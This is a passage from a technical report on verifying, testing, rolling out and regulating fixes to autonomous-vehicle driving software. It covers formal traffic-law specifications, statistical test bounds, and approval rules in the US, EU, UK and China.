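Proofs about a whole drive are harder still, because each steering command changes the next input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state in *Closing the Loop* that current solvers cannot handle the network sizes and vehicle dynamics of autonomous systems. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) says that one common method is limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, and that directly verifying planners with millions of neurons is intractable. Tools that verify the network's program code, including its rounding errors, are even more limited. Networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper end of what they can handle, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*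 (2025).

### Certifying a retrained prediction model

For prediction models, researchers can get a statistical guarantee instead. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, add random noise to a pedestrian's recorded path thousands of times and count how often the forecast stays acceptably close to what the pedestrian did next. From the count they calculate a radius within which errors in the recorded path cannot make the combined forecast unacceptable:

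radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of acceptable forecasts, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.4 metres and p is 97.7%, the radius is 0.8 metres. That total covers the whole recorded path, so if all eight recorded positions of one pedestrian were off by the same amount, each could be off by about 28 centimetres.

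The method works with large models because it only needs to run them. But the certificate applies to the combined forecast from many noisy runs, so a developer who puts the original model in the car does not get the guarantee. Each certificate also covers one recorded situation whose outcome is already known. In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues counted a result as acceptable if the best of 20 forecasts was within two metres of the true path on average. A planner cannot identify the best forecast in advance, and two metres can separate a pedestrian on the kerb from one in the lane.

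Every retraining may also invalidate old proofs. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how verifiers can reuse much of an earlier proof when the weights change only slightly, for example in the last layer. After a large change, many earlier results no longer carry over, according to *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023).

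Another approach limits retraining so that the old guarantee still holds. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region of weights in which every model meets a requirement, and moves any update that falls outside the region back into it. In the two-weight example, the car must not stop for a parked lorry, whose score equals the first weight. A developer could therefore keep that weight at or below 0.4. Training on the school bus alone would raise both weights to 0.5, but the limit reduces the first to 0.4. The bus then scores 0.9 and the lorry 0.4, so the car handles both correctly.

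Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on small images and text. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied it to reinforcement learning in simple grid worlds, where it preserved the old safety rules, while methods that only discouraged large changes sometimes failed to preserve them. Neither group tested it on driving. For now, a developer who retrains a full-size prediction model has to rely mainly on tests.

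### A verified fallback controller

A developer can also prove properties of a simpler controller that takes over in an emergency, and leave the large model unproven. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this approach, called the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally drives, and a monitor switches between it and a simple controller that engineers can verify. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the car safe.

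Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 6 m/s², and needs 0.2 seconds to respond. At 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres before braking and another 16.1 metres before stopping. If the monitor always switches before the gap to a stationary vehicle falls below 19 metres, the car cannot hit that vehicle, whatever the complex model outputs. The proof does not depend on the model's weights, so it remains valid after any amount of retraining.

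It does depend on the measured gap. If the perception software measures 19 metres when the true gap is 17, the car hits the vehicle at about 17 km/h. Engineers can add a margin for errors of known size, but no margin helps if the software misses the vehicle altogether. Lin and colleagues note that designers prefer safety systems to intervene as late as possible. This avoids needless braking but leaves the least room for such errors.

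Giving the monitor its own sensor would reduce this dependence. A radar that only has to detect large objects ahead is easier to test than a network that interprets a whole scene. However, a radar cannot read a traffic light or recognise a police officer's signal, so it is better suited to avoiding collisions than to enforcing most traffic laws. Stopping is also not always safe, for example on a level crossing.

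Anisimov and colleagues point out that the fallback, like other run-time corrections, can hide a decline in the main model. The developer should therefore also test a retrained model with the fallback switched off.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Where proof is impossible, the developer needs to know how much a successful test is worth. Suppose a fix has the same chance p of causing a new failure in every scenario, and the scenarios are independent. The chance that n scenarios are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

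(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With FixDrive's patches, Apollo still finished every journey it had finished before in the 269 official scenarios. If all 269 are counted as runs without a new failure, the patches could still cause new failures in up to 1.1% of scenarios. At that rate, a fleet that met 10,000 comparable situations a week would have about 110 new failures. However, a new failure was possible only in the 244 scenarios that Apollo had passed before, and counting only those raises the bound slightly, to 1.2%.

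A developer would need 30,000 scenarios with no new failures to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. A single new failure weakens the result considerably. The best Diffusion Planner runs in ContinualDrive failed one of 48 scenarios that the planner had previously passed, which is compatible with a true rate of new failures of up to 9.5%.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the same formula to calculate how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a fatality to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. At two million miles a week, roughly the Waymo fleet's pace in the autumn of 2025, this would take more than two and a half years.

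Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even longer, because a safer car may still have some fatal accidents during the test. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion kilometres for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres.

### Why the formula is usually too optimistic

Engineers fill scenario suites with situations that are difficult, that cover a legal requirement or that the car once failed, rather than with a random sample of driving. A rate of 1.1% on such a suite could therefore correspond to a much higher or lower rate on the road.

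The scenarios are often not independent either. If 270 scenarios consist of 27 situations with ten small variations each, and all the variations of a situation pass or fail together, the developer has only 27 independent results, and the bound is about 11% instead of 1.1%.

Engineers may also have adjusted the fix until it passed its tests. Shaw and colleagues warn that automated repairs can become too specialised to a test suite and cause new faults in other scenarios. A developer can limit this by keeping some scenarios hidden until the fix is final. Scenarios drawn at random from fleet logs would give a better estimate of how the fix performs in ordinary driving, but would include very few school buses or flooded roads. Those situations need separate tests, whose results the developer can weight by how often each situation occurs.

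A software change also weakens evidence from mileage, because the fleet drove those miles on the old version. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and receives a new model every six weeks, each version collects only 12 million miles. Even with no serious crashes in that time, the upper bound on the serious-crash rate is one per four million miles.

The developer can keep some of the old evidence if the impact analysis supports it. Motorway miles should still count after a patch for turns at junctions, since the patch's trigger never occurs on motorways. If the developer retrains the prediction model instead, the old miles are still useful background, but any of them could have gone differently with the new forecasts. Being able to reuse old evidence is probably the clearest testing advantage of a patch over retraining.

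### What the safety standards require

Four documents set out most of the safety work for automated vehicles. They cover different sources of danger, and a single fix may fall under all of them:

| Document | What it covers | What a developer has to do after a change |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronic systems and their software | Analyse the impact, approve the change, and repeat and record the affected safety work |
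| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned | Re-evaluate the affected scenarios and continue to monitor the vehicles in use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Revisit the component's safety requirements, data and tests where the change affects them |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole autonomous product | Update every claim and piece of evidence that the change affects |

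If a typing error in a patch set the yielding distance to 1.5 metres instead of 15, ISO 26262 would apply. A prediction model that works as designed but misjudges an oncoming driver falls under ISO 21448. If the developer retrains the model, ISO/PAS 8800 also becomes relevant, because the new training data may lack situations that the old data contained.

These documents prescribe a process but do not specify how many clean scenarios or miles are enough for an update. Ghalan and colleagues argue that all four standards depend on engineers being able to list the ways a component might fail, which is hardest for the end-to-end models that drive best. In practice, the developer has to decide how much evidence is enough and defend that decision in the safety case.

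### Staged rollout, shadow testing and rollback

Tests before release leave some uncertainty, so a developer can continue testing while the update reaches the fleet. In *shadow testing*, the new software runs in the car and receives live sensor data, but the old software still drives. At an investor event in 2019, Tesla described testing a network this way to predict when another car was about to cut in. It ran the network in customers' cars and collected its mistakes for further training before letting it influence the driving.

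Shadow testing suits prediction models because the log soon records what the other driver did. It is less useful for a strategy patch. If the patched planner would have waited but the real car went, nobody can observe how traffic would have reacted to the waiting car. Open-loop tests have the same weakness.

In a *staged rollout*, a small part of the fleet receives the new version first. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends this particularly for machine-learning components, because the full impact of changing them may be hard to determine. Tesla's Robotaxi fleet, for example, ran early builds of version 15 about four months before the first customers received it. Waymo installed its school-bus hotfix in stages, starting six days after the decision to release it.

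The size of the first stage determines which errors it can reveal. Suppose 5% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week gets a new version, and a car meets a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles. The first stage then produces about 100 encounters in a week. An error that occurs in one encounter in ten would almost certainly appear, but one that occurs in one in 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance. Waymo's rollout covered at most nine school days, so careful monitoring could still have missed a rarer form of the violation.

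A staged rollout is useful only if the developer can reverse it. Before the first stage, engineers should decide which events would stop the rollout, such as any collision or a new kind of failure that happens twice. They can undo a patch by deleting the rule and undo retraining by restoring the old weights. They may have to reverse several changes together if, for example, they tuned a patch to the new prediction model's forecasts.

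Rollback also brings back the original violation. If a school-bus fix made cars stop dangerously on fast roads, restoring the old software would prevent those stops, but the cars would pass school buses illegally again. The developer would therefore need an operating restriction ready, such as keeping the cars off the road during school pickup and drop-off times, to apply until a better fix had passed its tests.

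## Tracing a fix to traffic law and approval rules

After a fix passes its tests, the developer may still have to justify it to the authorities. The police or a court may ask how it relates to the law the car broke, and a vehicle regulator may ask whether the developer should have reported it or asked permission to install it. These questions are separate, because an approved update can still implement a traffic law incorrectly, and a developer can release an update that implements the law correctly without filing a required report.

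### From a Chinese speed limit to a log entry

Suppose a car drives through thick fog in a Chinese city at 42 km/h. Article 42 of the national traffic law, as translated in China Daily's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Road Traffic Safety* (2015), requires drivers to slow down in fog, rain, snow and similar weather but specifies no speed. Article 46(3) of the State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法实施条例* (2017), sets a limit of 30 km/h when fog, rain, snow, dust or hail cuts visibility to 50 metres or less.

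Shortening this rule to "30 km/h in bad weather" makes it too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Article 46(3) doesn't apply in light rain with a clear view. On expressways, Article 81 sets limits of 60 km/h when visibility is below 200 metres, 40 km/h below 100 metres and 20 km/h below 50 metres, and below 50 metres the driver must also leave at the nearest exit. Article 46(4) applies the 30 km/h limit to icy, snowy or muddy roads whatever the visibility.

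The next step is a specification that a computer can check. FixDrive and μDrive both rely on the formal traffic laws that Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, wrote to test Apollo. Their language describes weather by the degree of rain, fog and snow, each from 0 to 1, and by visibility in metres. In that vocabulary, the fog part of Article 46(3) could read:

□((fog ≥ 0.5 and visibility ≤ 50) → speed ≤ 30)

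The arrow means "if, then". The fog threshold of 0.5 comes from REDriver, where Sun and colleagues used it to define a foggy day for the rule on fog lights. It does not appear in the regulations.

A μDrive rule for the same clause could look like this, with an exclamation mark for "not":

```
rule "Article 46(3), fog"
trigger
  always
condition
  is_foggy
  visibility_leq(50)
  !is_motorway
then
  max_speed(28)
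until
  fog_stopped
end
```

The visibility condition would have to be added to μDrive, whose published weather conditions cover only whether it is raining, foggy or snowing. Without it, the rule would slow the car even in thin fog. The trigger "always" makes the car keep checking the conditions, whereas a trigger at the start of the fog would check visibility only once, when the fog might still be thin. The cap is 28 rather than 30 because a car at exactly 30 has a robustness of zero, which counts as a violation even though the law allows that speed.

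The last link is the log. Wang and colleagues define a record that holds, for every time step, the scene and events the car perceived, the planner's settings and the active rules. With invented figures and a fog value of 0.6 throughout, three entries might contain the following, to which the last column adds the score under the formula:

| Time | Visibility | Active rule | Speed cap | Actual speed | Robustness at that moment |
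|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | None | None | 42 km/h | 10 |
| 1 s | 40 m | Article 46(3), fog | 28 km/h | 42 km/h | −0.1 |
| 4 s | 40 m | Article 46(3), fog | 28 km/h | 28 km/h | 2 |

The rule fired at one second and the car followed it, but the drive as a whole still fails. If the car slows steadily, it stays above 30 km/h for about two and a half seconds after the fog thickens. The regulations include no grace period, although a police officer would probably allow one.

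A developer could write a grace period into the formula by requiring the speed to fall to 30 km/h within three seconds. LawBreaker's traffic-light rules use similar time windows. In the obvious version, □(thick fog → ◇[0,3] speed ≤ 30), the symbol ◇[0,3] means "at some point in the next three seconds", so a car could still drive through the fog at 40 km/h, as long as it slowed to 30 once every three seconds.

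The score of −0.1 is also misleading, because a score's sign shows whether the car broke the rule but its size indicates little about how badly. An if-then formula holds when its condition is false or its consequence is true, so its score is the larger of the scores for those two cases. At one second, the fog value exceeds its threshold by only 0.1, while the speed exceeds the limit by 12. The larger of −0.1 and −12 is −0.1, and a car at 90 km/h would get the same score. Mixing units in this way may explain why unmodified Apollo scored only 0.0 and −0.2 on Article 46 in FixDrive's bad-weather scenario.

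### Interpretation in the formal law

Speed limits are among the easiest traffic laws to formalise. LawBreaker examines 60 Chinese traffic rules that constrain a vehicle's behaviour. It formalises 57 of them but tests only 24 in simulation, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings. Apollo broke 14 of the 24. None of the 12 highway rules could be tested, so the expressway speed limits for fog went unchecked. The three rules that LawBreaker could not formalise include a duty to obey ferry staff's instructions, which it describes as too vague.

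*No driver, No Regulation?* (2022), a study of how to monitor automated cars for legal driving, also notes that Chinese traffic law often restricts behaviour in fuzzy language. Someone has to replace the fuzzy words with numbers. For example, Article 42 requires drivers to confirm that it is safe before passing a flashing amber light, and LawBreaker's users have to decide what behaviour counts as confirming it.

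Formalisation can also change what a law requires, for example by turning a permission into a duty. Article 38 allows vehicles to pass on green, but LawBreaker's formula requires a car within two metres of the stop line to start moving within two time steps if nobody ahead has priority. This is a sensible way to catch cars that block traffic, but a car that violates the formula has not necessarily committed a finable offence.

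The red-light formula is too lenient because it requires a car within two metres of the line to stop within three time steps, but not to stop before the line. A car that rolled over the line and stopped in the junction could therefore satisfy the formula, though a separate rule on where to stop should catch the mistake.

The software that evaluates the formulas can also miss violations. In two of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, Apollo failed to yield while turning and crashed. LawBreaker's checker reported no violation in either because it did not support complicated right-of-way judgements. In one of them, it gave the green-light clause a score of 14.4, indicating clear compliance. Wang and colleagues found both violations by inspecting the drives.

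British rules raise the same problems. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a prototype that turns the Highway Code into machine-readable rules. Rule 226, on lights in poor visibility, became two rules, one requiring headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced" and one requiring the car to switch off its fog lights when visibility is clear. The prototype defines neither condition, so the car's other software has to determine when each holds. In moderate haze, it might determine that neither does, and then no rule about fog lights would apply.

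### Are readable rules more accountable?

The main argument for readable rules is that an outsider can find mistakes in them without access to the car. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that FixDrive's patches are easier to interpret than REDriver's small changes to waypoints.

A reader who knows Article 81 would notice that the fog rule, which caps the speed at 28 km/h, leaves out expressways. The developer might then add a second rule that caps the speed at 18 km/h in thick fog on expressways. But μDrive checks a rule's conditions only when the rule starts. If the car joins an expressway with the first rule already active, that rule stays in force, and μDrive rejects the second because both set the maximum speed. The car may then drive at 28 km/h where the limit is 20. A careful reader could find this mistake from the two rules and the definition of the language, but nobody could find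 a comparable one by reading a network's weights.

A readable rule is not proof that the car obeyed it, however. Wang and colleagues issued a μDrive command to switch on the fog lights, as Article 58 requires, but it had no effect because Apollo's vehicle model did not support fog lights. A list of active rules would have included the command even though the lights stayed off.

The log can also contain incorrect weather data, which Apollo gets from the input that Wang and colleagues added. If that input gave a visibility of 80 metres when the true figure was 40, the fog rule would stay off, and the formula, calculated from the same log, would show no violation. To prove compliance, a developer would need an independent measurement, such as one from a roadside visibility sensor.

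FixDrive adds another step at which the meaning can shift. Its language model receives the original wording of the law, but whether the repaired drive passes depends on the formal version. If that version leaves out part of the law, a repair that doesn't account for that part can still pass. A human reader would have to compare the law, its formal version and the rule.

Now suppose the developer retrains the driving model instead. No part of the new weights corresponds to Article 46(3), so the link to the law has to run through the records of how engineers trained and tested the model:

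- The training data should include drives in fog with measured visibility and lawful speeds, but they show only what the model saw, not what it learned.
- The reward can include the speed limit, but another term may outweigh it, as in the Highway Code example where copying the expert could earn more than obeying every rule.
- Tests in fog measure the behaviour itself, but 300 clean and independent drives are still compatible with violations in up to 1% of similar ones.

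A readable rule is better evidence of what the developer intended, but with either fix, someone still has to compare the measured speed and visibility with the law to show that the car complied on a given drive. The patch does make diagnosis faster when the car breaks the limit. If the rule never fired, engineers can start with the weather input or the rule's conditions. If it fired and the car still drove too fast, they can start with the planner or the brakes. With a retrained model, they would have to replay the drive to learn as much.

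In China, manufacturers may soon need such evidence themselves. A draft revision of the traffic law had its first reading in August 2026. It would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for handling any violation that occurs while the automated-driving function is active, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In an unofficial translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, owners and drivers have a right to contest camera evidence, for example because they were avoiding an emergency. If manufacturers get the same right, a log of why the car acted as it did would be valuable to them.

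### Reporting in the United States

Whether a fix needs approval generally depends on how it changes the vehicle's behaviour, not on whether engineers edited a rule or retrained a network.

The US federal government does not require approval before manufacturers release a vehicle. They certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and they can then change the software without federal approval. The federal regulation on defect reports, 49 CFR Part 573, requires a manufacturer to report a safety-related defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists.

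The defect, not the update, triggers the report. If driving too fast in fog creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the developer must report it whether it writes a patch, retrains the model or has no fix yet. If the developer considers the behaviour a minor breach of state traffic law, it can release either fix without a report. NHTSA can disagree, investigate and order a recall, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement.

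The recall report identifies the affected vehicles, describes the defect and the remedy, and lists in order the events that led to the decision. A manufacturer can add the remedy later, as Waymo did for freeway construction zones, or install it before filing, as Waymo did for school buses. The manufacturer must also send quarterly progress reports, and other federal rules require it to keep records of malfunctions that may be related to safety. But it doesn't have to say whether the remedy changed written rules or trained weights, which helps explain why recall filings seldom do.

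### California's permits

California also requires a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. Under the rules its DMV introduced in 2018, a manufacturer must describe the vehicle's operational design domain and certify that the car is designed to obey traffic law within it. The manufacturer needs new approval to widen that domain, for instance to new areas or types of road, but does not normally need it for a fix that changes only how the car drives within the approved domain, whether the fix is a patch or a new model.

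The manufacturer must also send the DMV a copy of any Part 573 report about its automated technology. State law requires the car to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must remain available for three years. If a car broke the speed limit in fog but did not crash, there would be no such record unless the developer chose to keep one.

Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices link each fix more directly to a named violation. The DMV can also require its consent before driving resumes, as in Waymo's freeway ban of November 2026, in which case it judges the fix before the cars return.

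### UN regulations and European type approval

The European Union, Britain, Japan and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. UN Regulation 156 governs later software updates. It defines software as digital data and instructions, and its definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters. Retraining produces new weights, which are data, and a μDrive rule changes parameters, so the regulation covers both kinds of fix.

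Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved system or adds or alters functions. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept the change on the existing evidence, ask for more tests or require a new approval. Otherwise, the manufacturer records the assessment and releases the update.

The fog fix would need this assessment whether it was made by a run-time patch or by retraining. The developer could argue that the patch affects only speed in thick fog, and support the claim with a few tests. A retrained model would probably need more evidence, because it is harder to argue that retraining left every other approved behaviour unchanged.

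Regulation 156 also sets out what the manufacturer must record. It must be able to identify every software version and verify that nobody has altered it, typically with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. For each update, it must document the purpose, the vehicles and systems affected, and the checks it carried out. Approved systems can carry a software identification number, which changes when an update leads to an extended or new approval. The manufacturer's update process also needs a certificate, valid for up to three years.

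UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads but a person must be ready to take over. The system must obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates. Its data recorder stores events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres, and investigators must be able to tell which software was installed at the time. The recorder does not have to store which decision rule was active, so the last link in the fog example goes beyond what the regulation requires.

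A newer UN regulation covers automated driving systems more generally, including vehicles without a driver. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and continued reporting once the vehicles are in use. If an update undermined part of the safety case, the manufacturer would have to revise the case, whichever kind of fix the update contained.

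Under the EU's general approval procedure, set by Regulation 2018/858, the manufacturer must tell the approval authority without delay about any change to the information on which the approval rests. The authority then chooses between a revision (no new tests), an extension (usually new tests) and a completely new approval. Regulation 2022/1426 adds technical requirements for fully automated vehicles, including a requirement to report safety problems in service. Neither regulation has a separate category for retrained weights.

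### Britain's authorisation scheme

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving vehicles, which requires that a vehicle be able to drive itself "safely and legally". Under the Act, a vehicle travels legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This differs from a formula that begins with "always", which a single violation makes false. One speeding violation in fog would not by itself show that a car no longer qualified, but a pattern of them might.

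A company has to take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a criminal offence. The Act leaves most details to later regulations and to the conditions of each authorisation, including which software changes a company must report and what data it must keep. The government has aimed to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so a developer cannot yet rely on a settled threshold for either kind of fix.

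### Over-the-air updates in China

China has the clearest requirement for advance approval. A 2022 notice from its industry ministry divides over-the-air updates into three groups. The manufacturer can release an update that does not affect the vehicle's approved technical performance after filing a record. If an update changes approved technical parameters, the manufacturer must also show that the vehicle still meets the standards. Updates that affect automated-driving functions at Level 3 or above, which can drive without constant human supervision, need the ministry's approval.

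A patch for driving in fog and a retrained planner would both belong in the third group on such a vehicle. The size of the change doesn't affect the category, though the ministry might want less evidence for a single speed cap. Robotaxis in city pilot programmes must also meet the conditions of their local permits.

In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision of these updates and of recalls. A manufacturer that corrects a safety defect with an update must treat the update as a recall, so a fix may need both approval and a recall filing. A mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It requires an update management system much like that of UN Regulation 156, with records of software versions and their effects.

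The draft traffic law could add another restriction. Article 21, in the unofficial translation, bars anyone from changing a vehicle's registered features or safety parameters without authorisation. Whether this would cover a software speed limit depends on what the authorities register.

### Changes that the car makes by itself

An approved μDrive rule changes the planner's settings every time it triggers, but it does not change the software the developer submitted. If the tests and the approval covered the rule, its use in fog is ordinary operation. The same applies when a trajectory check alters a path or when a network with unchanged weights responds differently to a new scene.

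If cars store new rules while driving, as REINS does, or retrain their own weights on the road, two cars that left the factory with identical software could behave differently within days, and neither would match the version in the manufacturer's records. This is hard to reconcile with Regulation 156, which relies on the manufacturer to assess each update and identify each version. In China, a change made this way to a Level 3 function would bypass the ministry's approval.

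American federal rules leave more freedom because they require no approval. The developer would still have to report any resulting safety defect, and would need to work out which cars had acquired the faulty rule. It could avoid most of these problems by having the cars generate new rules without using them. Engineers would then test these rules, choose the good ones and send them to the whole fleet as a numbered update.
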